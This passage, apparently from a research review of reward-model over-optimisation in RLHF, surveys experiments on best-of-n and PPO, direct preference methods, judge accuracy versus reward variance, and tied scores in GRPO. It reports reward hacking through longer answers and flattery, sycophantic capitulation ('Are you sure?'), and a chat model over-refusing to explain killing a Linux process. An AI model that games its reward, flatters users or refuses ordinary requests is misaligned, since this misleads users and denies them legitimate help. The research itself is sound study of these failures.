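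The proxy reward was harder to model. It grew roughly linearly with d at large distances, but no formula fitted it well, and the fits underestimated it when extrapolated. This is a problem for developers because the proxy reward is the only one of the two they can see in real training.

### What moves the peak

Larger judges raised the peak gold reward. With the policy and data held fixed, both best-of-n constants changed smoothly with the logarithm of the judge's size. For reinforcement learning, a single value of α fitted every judge, so only β changed. The team could therefore predict the peak from a judge's size.

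More labels also gave higher gold rewards and less over-optimisation, though less regularly. Below about 2,000 comparisons, judges of every size were close to guessing. One pass through 2,000 comparisons left the average log-loss at 0.686, against 0.693 for a coin flip. Four passes through the same 2,000 lowered it only to 0.684 and didn't change the gold reward, while one pass through 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655 and raised the gold reward substantially. This indicates that the judges were limited by too little data rather than too few training steps. Large judges needed nearly as many comparisons as small ones to do better than near-chance, but this contradicted other results inside OpenAI, and the team warned that it may be a quirk of their set-up.

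They also suspected that two judges with the same loss on held-out pairs would be equally robust to optimisation, regardless of their size or how much data they were trained on, but found only weak evidence for this.

A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimisation than the 1.2-billion one because it started from a higher level, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was almost the same size. The more capable policy therefore did not find the judge's mistakes sooner in this experiment. The comparison covers only two policies, both weak by present standards. The team thought neither could deliberately manipulate a judge, and warned that the formulas may not hold for models that can.

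Reinforcement learning uses more KL divergence than best-of-n because each PPO update starts from the result of the one before. The divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, so its square root, d, is roughly proportional to training time. The two methods looked much more alike when gold reward was plotted against proxy reward instead of KL divergence. Reinforcement learning at first needed more proxy reward than best-of-n to reach the same gold reward, but peaked at a higher gold reward.

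With a 1.2-billion-parameter policy and a judge of the same size, gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, whatever the KL penalty. A stronger penalty made training settle at a shorter distance, so it worked like stopping early. It also raised the proxy reward at a given distance without raising gold reward, which widened the gap between the two. Gao and colleagues cautioned that this finding could be particularly sensitive to the training settings. PPO also limits the size of each update, which indirectly slows the drift from the starting policy, and they could not explain why this seemed to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit penalty.

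### The curve with human labels

The gold-model method is useful only if people would also see the decline, and Stiennon and colleagues had already found that they do. They used PPO to train summarisation policies against an early version of their reward model, varying the KL coefficient, and asked annotators to compare each policy's summaries with those the Reddit users had written.

With light optimisation, annotators liked the summaries more. With stronger optimisation, their preferences fell further below what the judge predicted, and eventually the judge's scores were negatively correlated with annotators' preferences. One of the policies reached a KL divergence of 250.

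The team also used human evaluation to compare best-of-n selection by its reward models with selection by ROUGE, a fixed formula that counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a reference summary. Quality peaked sooner, and at a much lower level, with ROUGE than with any of the reward models. Over-optimisation therefore also occurs with fixed formulas, and a learned judge can withstand more selection than a crude formula before quality falls.

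The annotators' choices also show that ROUGE becomes less reliable as policies improve. It agreed with annotators on about 57% of pairs of summaries written by models trained only to imitate, but on about 50%, no better than chance, when the summaries came from a model trained on human feedback. The reward models still agreed with annotators 62% of the time on summaries from the feedback-trained models, but they favoured length more than people did. When an edit improved a summary by making it shorter, people preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, while the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model preferred it only 62.6% of the time. A policy could exploit that difference by writing longer summaries.

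These results support the synthetic method's central assumption, that a judge trained on a limited set of comparisons can lead a policy to produce output that the source of the labels rates poorly. They also rule out the idea that the decline is an artefact of using one neural network to score another. But they are too coarse to confirm the details. The human curve comes from one task and one early judge, and it measures win rate, which can't exceed 100%, whereas gold reward has no upper limit. The curve can't be used to recover α and β or to check that the peak moves smoothly with the judge's size.

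### Over-optimisation without a separate judge

DPO has no separate reward model and generates no responses during training, so it might seem to have nothing to over-optimise. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested this with DPO and two related methods, identity preference optimisation (IPO) and sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC). All three train on the margin m, the difference between the implicit rewards of the chosen and the rejected response, but they differ in what they do with it:

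| Method | Loss | Effect on the margin |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | −log σ(m) | Always pushes it up, but ever more weakly |
| IPO | (m − 1)² | Pulls it towards 1 from either side |
| SLiC | max(0, 1 − m) | Pushes it up to 1, then leaves it alone |

The team trained open language models from the Pythia family, with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, on 92,000 human comparisons of Reddit summaries from the OpenAI project. They used seven values of the KL coefficient β for each method and size, 63 combinations in all, and trained for a single pass through the data. GPT-4 Turbo then judged how often each model's summaries of 256 held-out posts beat those in the dataset.

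Win rates also rose and then fell as β decreased and the models moved further from their starting point. With a loose KL limit, most of the 6.9-billion-parameter models did best after only a quarter of the data, then got worse as their KL divergence kept growing. No model had yet seen any comparison twice, so memorising repeated examples can't explain the decline.

IPO showed the least over-optimisation, with little or none in its largest model. DPO and SLiC performed about equally. SLiC also stops increasing the margin once it reaches 1, so IPO's advantage may come from reducing margins that have grown too large.

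Model size mattered more here than in the OpenAI experiment. At the same settings, the 1-billion-parameter model moved much further from its starting point than the larger models did and began to deteriorate almost at once. The two findings are compatible because Gao and colleagues varied the size of the policy while keeping the judge fixed. In DPO the policy is also the judge, so a larger policy is also a better judge.

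The reinforcement-learning formula fitted the win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL divergence. A quadratic curve in d, the shape of the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well, so the data confirm that win rates rise and then fall, but don't show which formula is better. With 256 posts, each win rate has a margin of error of about ±6 percentage points, so the evidence comes from the pattern across many models. Rafailov and colleagues saw similar curves when they trained Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 on Anthropic's dataset.

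In the OpenAI experiment, the gold model both labelled the training data and scored the results. For these curves, people labelled the data and GPT-4 Turbo scored the results, so a falling win rate could partly mean that the policy was fitting annotator preferences that GPT-4 Turbo's scores did not reflect.

Length accounts for some of the decline. When the team added a length correction to training, win rates changed at each level of KL divergence, but the rise and fall remained and may even have become more pronounced. The corrected model did worse than the standard one at low divergence. Response length explained more of a model's implicit reward in small models than in large ones, and more when the KL limit was tight. The team hypothesises that a model with little capacity or a tight KL limit learns the simplest feature that separates good answers from bad ones and then extends it too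 far.

### Why direct methods drift

The DPO loss depends only on how the probabilities of labelled responses change relative to each other, not on where the rest of the probability goes. Rafailov and colleagues illustrate this with a prompt that has three possible responses. One annotator prefers A to B, another prefers B to A, and nobody has labelled C. If the reference policy gives all three equally often, the loss is lowest whenever A and B are equally likely. A policy that gives A and B half the time each therefore has the same minimum loss as one that gives each of them once in 2,000 answers and C the rest of the time.

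Real datasets label only a tiny fraction of the possible responses, so a great many policies reach an equally low DPO loss, and some of them favour responses that no annotator has seen. A separate reward model is just as unconstrained on unlabelled responses, but PPO makes such a response more likely only after the policy has generated it and it has received a high score. PPO's KL penalty also applies to the responses the policy generates. DPO has neither check, so which unlabelled responses gain probability depends on how the network generalises.

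The team confirmed this in a toy problem small enough to track every possible output. They trained a small network, which made a short series of three-way choices, on one labelled pair. Under all three methods, a substantial share of the probability moved to sequences outside the data, and the preferred sequence often lost probability too. DPO's results varied a lot from run to run, as expected if many solutions have the same loss. Training on a single pair is an extreme case, which the team chose to make the effect visible.

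Preferred responses normally lose some probability during DPO. Averaged over responses from the reference policy, log(π/π₀) equals −KL(π₀ ‖ π), which is never positive. Developers often fine-tune the reference policy on the preferred responses before DPO, so those responses resemble its own output, and almost any movement away from the reference policy makes them less likely on average. In the summarisation experiments, win rates at first improved as this happened and fell only later, so the drop in probability is not in itself a warning sign.

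A second explanation concerns the way language models build a response one token at a time. In this analysis, the value of a partial response includes the term

β · log Σ exp(Q/β)

where the sum runs over every possible next token and Q is the model's implicit estimate of that token's value. When β is small, this is close to the largest Q among them. If the model happens to overestimate a token that never followed this text in the data, that one estimate can raise the value of everything leading up to it. This would explain why a loose KL limit does more damage even though training never samples a new response.

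Among models of the same size, the win rate had no clear relation to the usual training statistics (the loss and how accurately the implicit reward predicted annotators' choices). A developer using DPO therefore has to test the model's output to know when to stop training.

### What a gold model leaves out

Gao and colleagues say the main limitation of their method is that it cannot detect a gap between the labels and what people want. The riddle shows how such a gap can go unnoticed. With 30,000 samples, the winning answer was a pothole that lets water in and damages passing vehicles. The gold model scored it 0.55, above the 0.48 it gave the correct answer, the sponge, so the extra sampling counted as an improvement in the experiment.

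Errors of this kind can make the safe amount of optimisation look larger than it is. In the best-of-n example with α = 0.8 and β = 0.2, gold reward peaks at 147 samples. Suppose the gold model overrates the selected answers by 0.05·d² because it misses some of the same flaws as the annotators. True quality then follows the same formula with β = 0.25 and peaks at about 34 samples. A developer who stopped at the gold peak would have optimised too far, though true quality would only have fallen from 0.64 to 0.60.

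The synthetic labels are also easier to learn than human ones, because they have no noise and come from a model with the same architecture as the judges. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that researchers usually make the gold model much larger than the proxy to reflect that human preferences are too complex for a limited network to capture. A gold model with 6 billion parameters reflects this only loosely when the largest proxy has 3 billion. The policy, the proxies and the gold model also all started from GPT-3 models, so they may share mistakes that the gold reward would count as quality. The exact position of a peak in such an experiment is therefore a poor guide to where it would be with human annotators. Comparisons between judges of different sizes should be more reliable, since the same gold model scored them all.

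### Replications on newer models

Aouad and colleagues repeated the design in September 2026 with a much wider gap between the gold model and the proxies. Their gold model, a public reward model based on Llama 3.3, has 70 billion parameters. The proxies have between 0.6 and 4 billion and come from a separate family, Qwen3, so they are less likely to share the gold model's mistakes from pre-training. The team trained the proxies on up to 300,000 comparisons of answers to 1,000 real user prompts, and tested best-of-n on 128 new prompts with up to 8,192 responses each.

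They studied how the height of the peak grows with the number of comparisons, but did not fit the decline after it. The pattern was nearly the same when they replaced best-of-n with the exponentially tilted policy, which they approximated by reweighting the sampled responses. It also held when they drew labels at random from the Bradley–Terry model, which reversed about a third of the gold model's choices. This answers one objection to the original experiment, which used labels without noise. The distributions of gold reward were skewed for the four prompts they examined, so the results don't seem to depend on the normal distribution that their theory assumes. But they used no human labels and trained no policy, so it remains open whether the reinforcement-learning formula holds for current models.

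Recent work, including the 2026 study of reasoning judges, extends the method to LLM judges. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments on judges that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. These judges predicted preferences better than judges that answered directly, but the advantage shrank, and often reversed, once a policy was trained against them. This is a second case in which a judge's accuracy on held-out comparisons poorly predicted its performance in training.

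The measurements don't support the claim that true quality must eventually fall with every judge. When a judge's errors are normally distributed and independent of quality, best-of-n never lowers true quality, and the largest IPO model showed little or no decline over the range the researchers tested. With a good judge, the peak can also lie beyond any amount of sampling a developer could practically do. Wang and colleagues nevertheless call the eventual decline "a structural guarantee" when developers optimise a simplified score, and they cite a proof that a rise followed by a fall is inevitable for a broad class of methods that select among sampled responses.

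## Diminishing returns from more labels and more accurate judges

A developer can try to raise the peak of the gold-reward curve by collecting more comparisons or by building a judge that predicts them more accurately. Gao and colleagues found that more labels helped but had no clean formula for how much. Aouad and colleagues supply one. In their analysis, the largest achievable gain in true quality grows roughly as

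√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence the policy may use. Whichever of log M and K is smaller sets the limit, and a logarithm under a square root grows very slowly.

### Why the gain grows so slowly

The analysis assumes a large pool of possible responses whose true qualities are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each prompt makes a random fraction p of the pool admissible as answers. Annotators compare M pairs, which the developer chooses without knowing the qualities. The starting policy picks an admissible response without regard to quality, while the trained policy may use the labels in any way at all. Under these assumptions,

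gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

The part of the bound that involves K is the √(2K) limit from the previous section, multiplied by σ because quality in that section had a standard deviation of 1.

The part of the formula that involves M comes from counting responses. M comparisons cover at most 2M different responses, and the labels carry no information about any others, so choosing an unlabelled response gains nothing on average. A given prompt admits at most about 2pM of the labelled responses, and the policy can do no better than pick the best of them. The best of N normal draws is on average at most σ√(2 log N) above the mean. For any t > 0, if X is a single draw measured from the mean, exp(tX) averages exp(t²σ²/2). For the largest of the N draws, exp(tX) is at most the sum of exp(tX) over all N, so it averages at most N·exp(t²σ²/2). Taking logarithms, dividing by t and choosing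 the t that minimises the result gives the limit. The extra 1 in the formula covers prompts that admit no labelled response.

This argument would hold even if the annotators reported the exact quality of every response they saw. In this model, the limit therefore comes from how few responses the labels cover, and more careful annotators would not raise it.

Aouad and colleagues also proved that a developer can come close to the bound. One way is to take about √(2M) responses, compare every pair once to rank them all, and pick the highest-ranked admissible response. When M and K are large, the resulting gain is within a factor of about √2 of the bound. If the labels are noisy, ranking responses by the share of comparisons they win works almost as well once there are enough comparisons.

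Going from 10,000 comparisons to 1,000,000 raises log M from 9.2 to 13.8, a factor of 1.5. Ignoring constants, the bound grows with the square root of log M, so a hundred times as many labels raises it by about 22%. Doubling the bound from its value at 10,000 comparisons would take 10^16 comparisons.

The constants can matter, though. If each prompt admits only one response in a thousand, the same hundredfold increase takes 2pM from 20 to 2,000 and raises the bound by 58%. Returns still diminish, but they diminish later when each label is useful for fewer prompts.

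The formula also implies that the KL budget should grow like log M, where M is the number of labels. A smaller budget leaves some of the labels' value unused, and a larger one risks over-optimisation without increasing the achievable gain. With a hundred times as many labels, the budget should rise by about 4.6 nats. Best-of-n has a divergence of roughly log n − 1, so this increase corresponds to drawing a hundred times as many samples.

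The law alone predicts that quality will level off rather than fall. The proof that the bound is nearly achievable uses a judge whose score for each response is the response's expected quality given the labels. When a policy is optimised against such a judge, the true quality of its responses matches their scores on average. Quality falls only if the judge overrates some of the responses that the policy learns to produce more often, as an ordinary reward model can.

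### How well the law fits

Aouad and colleagues tested the law with the large gold model and small proxies described in the previous section. They trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, adding prompts in a fixed order with 300 comparisons each, and recorded the highest average gold reward that best-of-n reached with each proxy on new prompts. They then fitted a curve a + b·f(M) to these peaks, trying four choices of f. The table gives R², the share of the variation in the peaks that each curve accounts for:

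| Proxy and labels | √log M | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion, exact labels | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6 billion, noisy labels | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7 billion, noisy labels | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |

With exact labels, √log M also fit best of the four for the larger proxies, at 0.989 for 1.7 billion parameters and 0.972 for 4 billion. In the noisy runs, where 33.6% of the labels differed from the gold model's choice, the fits were slightly looser but had the same shape.

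The data rule out growth in proportion to M or √M but barely distinguish √log M from log M. For the smallest proxy the two fit about equally well, though log M fits marginally better when the labels are noisy. This similarity is expected, because if the two curves agree at 600 and at 300,000 comparisons, they differ in between by at most about 4% of the total rise. Beyond 300,000 they would separate slowly, with an increase to 30 million comparisons adding another 59% of that rise under √log M and 74% under log M.

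The good fit does not confirm the 22% figure, since each curve includes a free constant a. It is also weak evidence about the mechanism. The test prompts were new, so none of their responses appeared in the labels, and if the model were literally true, the labels would have been useless for them. Real judges generalise from one response to another, and the theory represents this only through the single number p.

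The formula also doesn't give a developer a usable KL budget directly. Best-of-n with 8,192 samples, the most in the experiment, reaches only about 8 nats. If the constants are ignored, log M passes 8 at about 3,000 comparisons, so labels beyond that should not have helped, but the peaks kept rising up to 300,000 comparisons. The law is more useful for scaling up a budget that the developer has already tuned on a smaller dataset.

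Three features of the experiment limit how well its results apply in practice. The number of prompts rose along with the number of comparisons, so the greater variety of prompts may explain as much of the gain as the additional comparisons. The team chose n using gold reward, which a developer cannot see. They also did not test human labels or full policy training. Human labels could give worse results than the noisy labels in the experiment, whose errors were all independent.

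### Objective mismatch

Lambert and Calandra (2023) argue in *The Alignment Ceiling* that a judge with higher accuracy on held-out comparisons does not necessarily train a better policy, although developers usually assume it will. They call this problem objective mismatch.

The term comes from model-based reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to predict how its surroundings will respond to its actions and plans with those predictions. Training rewards the predictor for accuracy, but the most accurate predictor is not necessarily the one that best helps the agent do its task.

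Developers optimise or choose three parts of RLHF separately: the judge, the policy, and the benchmarks or model comparisons used to evaluate the result. The judge's accuracy on held-out pairs typically tops out at 60–75%. Improving one part does not necessarily improve the next. Lambert and Calandra point to a Llama 2 chat model that refused to explain how to "kill" a Linux process, which means stopping a program. If a judge scores cautious phrases too highly, training can produce refusals like this while the reward rises steadily.

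DPO removes one of the gaps by merging the judge and the policy, but the developer still has to choose the preference data and the evaluation. Lambert and Calandra add that developers often use extra computation to look for stable runs in which reward keeps rising, which makes a mismatch more likely. They identify where accuracy and usefulness could diverge, but their position paper has no experiments to measure how often this happens.

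### Accurate judges that train slowly

In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out that accuracy depends only on the order in which a judge ranks responses, while reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart the scores are.

The simplest case is a policy with a separate adjustable parameter for each response. Leaving aside the KL penalty, a policy-gradient update changes the parameter for response y in proportion to

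π(y|x) · (r(x, y) − average reward)

One judge might score three responses 0, 0.5 and 1, while another scores them 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52. Both rank every pair correctly, but the updates from the second judge are 50 times smaller.

Razin and colleagues measure this spread by reward variance, the variance of the judge's scores over responses sampled from the policy for one prompt. They proved that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

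(average reward variance under the starting policy)^(−1/3)

The second judge's variance is 2,500 times lower, which makes this minimum time about 14 times longer. The bound applies to true quality as well as to the judge's score. The proof shows that updates start small and cannot grow quickly, because low variance flattens the training objective around the starting point as well as at it.

A perfectly accurate judge can therefore train a policy arbitrarily slowly. Razin and colleagues also constructed a judge that ranks almost every pair wrongly but trains a policy quickly. It gives one good response a high score and every other response a much lower one. The policy soon learns to produce the good response, so the judge's mistakes in ranking the others don't matter.

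The best judge also depends on the policy being trained. In another construction, two judges each single out a different good response. Each judge works well for policies that already produce that response occasionally, but barely works for policies that almost never produce it. A leaderboard that ranks judges without reference to a policy therefore cannot show which judge is best for a given policy.

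These proofs assume exact gradients and very small steps, and some of them assume the simple policy above. The team therefore tested the idea on a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters. A public reward model, ArmoRM, supplied the gold reward. The team trained five judges on different mixtures of responses sampled from the policy and responses from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. They made a sixth by compressing the gold reward so that it kept its ranking but separated responses less. All scores were on a common scale. The table shows four of the six judges:

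| Judge | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's responses | 0.63 | 66% | 63% |
| Trained on an even mixture | 0.56 | 64% | 76% |
| Trained only on UltraFeedback responses | 0.31 | 59% | 76% |
| Compressed gold reward | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |

The compressed gold reward raised gold reward much more slowly than less accurate judges did. Even the uncompressed gold reward, with a variance of 0.26, did worse than a learned judge for the first couple of passes through the prompts. After one pass, the rise in gold reward had a correlation of 0.83 with a judge's reward variance, −0.28 with its accuracy on the policy's responses, and −0.51 with its accuracy on UltraFeedback responses. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94.

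These correlations come from only six judges, and the compressed one, which the team built to be accurate but slow, lowers the accuracy figures. The comparison among the trained judges is more useful to a developer. Judges trained on UltraFeedback scored higher on UltraFeedback pairs, the kind of test a public benchmark provides, but they were less accurate on the responses that mattered and scored them closer together.

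The variance of a judge's scores affects how quickly gold reward rises more than the level it finally reaches. With longer training, gold reward levelled off sooner when policies were trained on the learned judges than on the gold reward itself, and sometimes fell. Policies trained against more accurate judges also tended to reach a given gold reward at a lower KL divergence. When the team trained several policies against four public reward models, the least accurate model had the highest variance for every policy. It produced the largest rise in its own score but not the largest rise in gold reward.

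Multiplying every score by 10 would raise the variance a hundredfold, but this is a doubtful remedy. With a KL penalty, it is equivalent to dividing the penalty coefficient by 10, so the optimal policy moves further from the reference policy and the judge's errors affect it more. Best-of-n avoids the issue because it uses only the judge's ranking of responses. Razin and colleagues show that a perfectly accurate judge is always optimal for this method.

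### The accuracy paradox

Some experiments seem to support the stronger claim that high judge accuracy does harm. In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained three sizes of T5, an older family of language models, to write long answers to ambiguous factual questions. Separate judges scored relevance, factuality and completeness. The team saved each judge at many points during its training, which gave them judges with accuracies from 0.49 to 0.69 for relevance, 0.64 to 0.77 for factuality and 0.44 to 0.70 for completeness. They then trained policies against these judges with PPO and stopped a run if its KL divergence passed a threshold.

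A moderately accurate judge produced the best policy on all three tasks and at all three sizes. Chen and colleagues suggest that the most accurate judges lead to overfitting, while moderately accurate ones give rewards better suited to the task.

Differences in reward variance could explain only part of the result. For T5-small, the judge that trained the best policy gave more variable rewards than the most accurate judge on relevance and completeness, but less variable rewards on factuality.

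A more serious weakness is how the team measured success. They scored the policies with three other reward models, which were 69.6%, 77.8% and 70.9% accurate. These accuracies were barely higher than those of the best training judges, so the evaluators could easily have misranked policies of similar quality. The team also picked the best run from many combinations of judge and training time, which partly selects for luck. Because a judge's accuracy rose with its training time, the experiment cannot separate the effect of accuracy from other effects of longer training, such as more extreme scores. One dataset and one judge architecture are too little to establish that developers should prefer a less accurate judge. The results are better evidence for the weaker claim that, within a narrow range, a difference of a few points in judges' held-out accuracy does not predict which policy will be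 best.

Held-out accuracy can also miss failures that the test set doesn't cover. In *GRRM*, Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained translation policies against two judges with held-out accuracies of 82.6% and 83.2%. On translation from English into seven languages, one policy scored 84 out of 100, while the other scored 65 because it had learned to answer in English. The held-out pairs covered only Chinese and English.

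### Tied and saturated scores

Reward variance falls to zero when a judge gives every response the same score. This is rare for a reward model, which outputs a number with many decimal places, but common for an LLM judge that marks out of 10.

A tie has a direct effect in group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used training algorithm. GRPO samples a group of responses to each prompt and gives each one an advantage:

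advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

Responses with positive advantages become more likely, and those with negative advantages less likely. If all the responses to a prompt get the same score, every advantage is zero and the judge contributes nothing to the update for that prompt.

Partial ties remove part of the signal. If six of eight responses score 0.8, one scores 0.6 and one scores 0, the advantages are about +0.5 for each of the six, −0.3 for the seventh and −2.6 for the last. The policy learns to avoid the worst response but learns nothing about which of the six is best.

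Dividing by the standard deviation solves the problem of scores that are distinct but close together, since 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52 yield the same advantages as 0, 0.5 and 1. But it creates another problem when nearly all the scores are tied. If seven responses score 10 and one scores 9, the eighth has an advantage of −2.6, the same as if it had scored 0. A random one-point variation in the judge's scoring then influences training as much as a very bad answer would.

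Saturation causes a plateau because ties become more common as the policy improves. Imagine a judge that gives full marks to any competent answer, and groups of eight responses. If each response independently earns full marks with the probability in the left column, the right column shows how often the whole group does:

| Chance of full marks | Groups with no training signal |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.4% |
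| 80% | 17% |
| 90% | 43% |
| 95% | 66% |
| 99% | 92% |

Training progress slows and then almost stops, although the answers may still be far from the best the model could write. Unlike in over-optimisation, the proxy reward also stops rising. A developer cannot tell from the scores whether quality has peaked or the answers have reached the top of the judge's scale.

In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score four responses to each of 5,000 user prompts on a scale from 0 to 100. The judge used only about 20 distinct scores and gave tied scores to 66.5% of response pairs, compared with 16.1% under the reference scores. Choosing the response it scored highest, with ties broken at random, captured 21% of the quality gain that perfect selection would have achieved.

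The usual check would not have revealed this. The judge's scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference scores overall, but at only 0.27 among responses to the same prompt. Most of the variation in both sets of scores was between prompts, so the overall correlation mainly reflected agreement about which prompts had received good answers. That agreement does not help best-of-n or GRPO, because both compare responses to the same prompt.

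A larger judge does not necessarily spread its scores more widely. In an experiment on research-level mathematics, *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026) compared judges' score distributions on a scale of 1 to 10. Two GPT-OSS models used much of the scale, while two Qwen3 models scored most solutions close to 10. The Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters did so more than the one with 30 billion.

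Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, counted tied rewards during GRPO training. Their judges checked medical and scientific answers against a list of criteria, and the policy sampled eight responses per question. With true-or-false verdicts, 26% to 69% of response pairs had equal rewards, depending on the models and the judging format, and in 3% to 39% of groups all eight responses had the same reward. Asking a small judge to check all the criteria in one call, which takes less compute, raised the share of these uniform groups on science questions from 5% to 25% for one policy and from 3% to 34% for another.

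### Getting more signal from the same judge

A judge that scores responses separately often gives the same score to responses it can tell apart. When Landesberg asked GPT-5 to compare responses directly in 7,000 pairs, ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9%, and the share of the possible gain achieved rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. GPT-5 was right on 78.5% of the pairs that had tied under separate scoring but differed in reference quality. Landesberg did not train a policy, and part of the improvement came from 500 easy pairs that included a deliberately unhelpful response. The improvement was also less consistent when the judge had to choose among four responses.

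Comparing every pair during training takes many judgements, since a group of eight responses contains 28 pairs. Yang and colleagues instead show the translation judge the whole group at once and ask for a ranking with scores. They tested this on idioms, slang and technical terms, pairing an expert's translation with a weaker machine translation. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked 51% of the pairs correctly when it scored each translation separately and 89% when it saw both together. Ties counted as errors, so the 51% reflects saturation as well as wrong choices.

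A simpler change is to have the judge score answers on a finer scale. When Zhang and colleagues replaced true-or-false verdicts with ratings from 0 to 10, ties became less common in all eight settings, and the trained policy scored higher in 10 of 16 comparisons. With GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, ratings led to a better policy in seven of eight comparisons, even though they lowered the judge's measured accuracy in all four settings.

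The evidence that a less accurate judge trained a better policy here is weaker than it appears. Many of the gains are about the size of the variation between repeated runs. The two accuracies are also not strictly comparable, because a rating one point off the reference gets 90% credit, while a wrong true-or-false verdict gets none. The final grader, GPT-OSS-120B, is from the same family as the judge and may share its preferences.

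Another of the team's comparisons suggests that fewer ties do not always mean better training. When GPT-OSS-20B judged medical answers without a written critique, the share of uniform groups for one policy rose from 6% to 39%. The resulting policy still scored 0.262 and 0.323 on the two medical tests, compared with 0.261 and 0.321 for the policy trained with critiques. The remaining groups evidently supplied enough signal for a run of that length.

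Yang and colleagues acknowledge that ranking within a group gives a high score to the best of several bad translations, because the judge compares them only with each other. The scores also have no common scale across groups, so the developer can no longer use their average to tell whether the policy is improving.

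## Exploiting the weaknesses of human judgement

Mistakes that annotators share limit how good a policy can become, even when the judge predicts the annotators' choices perfectly, because optimisation makes answers that exploit those mistakes more common.

Consider a feature that wins votes without improving an answer, such as flattery. Let s be the share of the policy's answers to a prompt that have the feature. For the exponentially tilted policy, lowering the KL coefficient β raises 1/β, and s then changes at the rate

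s · (1 − s) · (average reward with the feature − average reward without it)

Training makes flattery more common as long as flattering answers score higher on average than other answers. If annotators choose the flattering answer about 57% of the time, an accurate reward model scores it about 0.3 higher than the alternative. A policy that starts with 20% flattering answers reaches 25% at β = 1 and 83% at β = 0.1.

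How often the model flatters depends on the total score of each answer. If the honest answers are also more detailed and so score 0.3 higher overall, flattery falls to about 1% at β = 0.1, even if annotators still like it when all else is equal.

### Longer answers

RLHF tends to make answers longer. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the gain in reward came from length. They trained Llama-7B models with PPO on three datasets. WebGPT contains human judgements of long answers to questions, and Stack treats StackExchange upvotes as preferences. RLCD has no annotators, because a model was instructed to write both the better and the worse answers.

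The team sorted answers into narrow length bands and compared rewards before and after training within each band. Any gain within a band could not come from a shift to longer answers.

| Dataset | Average length before and after PPO (tokens) | Share of reward gain not due to length | Pairs in which the longer answer won | Correlation of reward with length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 → 230 | 2% | 56% | 0.72 |
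| Stack | 203 → 257 | 53% | 60% | 0.55 |
| RLCD | 59 → 94 | 27% | 63% | 0.67 |

On WebGPT, 98% of the gain came from longer answers. This estimate is rough, because training lengthened the answers so much that few length bands contained answers from both models. Tripling the KL coefficient kept the lengths closer together, but the share of the gain not due to length was still only 15%. The Stack figure may be high because its answers had little room to grow before reaching the length limit.

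The team then replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded the policy only for approaching a target length. Language models acting as annotators preferred this policy to the starting model 56% of the time on WebGPT, 59% on Stack and 64% on RLCD. The policies trained with reward models won 58%, 58% and 63% of the time, respectively.

These simulated annotators may favour long answers themselves, but that doesn't explain the whole result. When Singhal and colleagues picked the longest of eight answers from the starting model, the answers on WebGPT and RLCD were even longer but won only 48% and 52% of comparisons. They suggest that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive padding, so the policy had to become more descriptive to reach the target. Some of the added length was therefore probably useful.

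Annotators account for only part of the reward model's bias towards longer answers. They chose the longer WebGPT answer just 56% of the time, but the model's scores followed length closely. The model learned little from most pairs, and its most confident predictions, including the wrong ones, mostly favoured the longer answer. A more accurate judge would remove this exaggeration but still reproduce whatever preference for length the annotators have.

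Controls on length had mixed results. On WebGPT, omitting long outputs from the PPO updates cut the average length from 230 tokens to 127, and the resulting policy won 48% of comparisons with the standard one, a difference from 50% that could be due to chance. But the same control made training fail on the other two datasets. Every control applied during PPO lowered the reward, and answers still ended up longer than before training.

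Changing the judge's training data had larger effects. Singhal and colleagues balanced each dataset by removing pairs until the preferred answer was shorter as often as it was longer. On Stack, the policy trained with the new judge averaged 148 tokens, fewer than the starting model, and beat the standard policy 57% of the time. On WebGPT, the judge's accuracy dropped from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing, so the original judge had apparently learned little besides length. On RLCD, the judge's scores followed length almost as closely as before.

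Another method added preference pairs that ranked a poor answer to the right question above a good answer to a different question. On WebGPT, this halved the correlation with length without lowering accuracy. The resulting policy matched the standard one with answers of 139 tokens. The method improved the policy on Stack but made it worse on RLCD, and no control worked on all three datasets. These were small models from 2023, so the percentages are a poor guide to current systems.

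### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found it in all five AI assistants they tested. When a user questioned an answer with "Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. Accuracy fell by as much as 27% when a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer.

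To find out whether annotators encourage this, the team had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of responses from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful or more assertive. A logistic regression on these features predicted the annotators' choices correctly for 71.3% of new pairs. A preference model with 52 billion parameters was right about as often, so the features captured most of what the preference model could learn.

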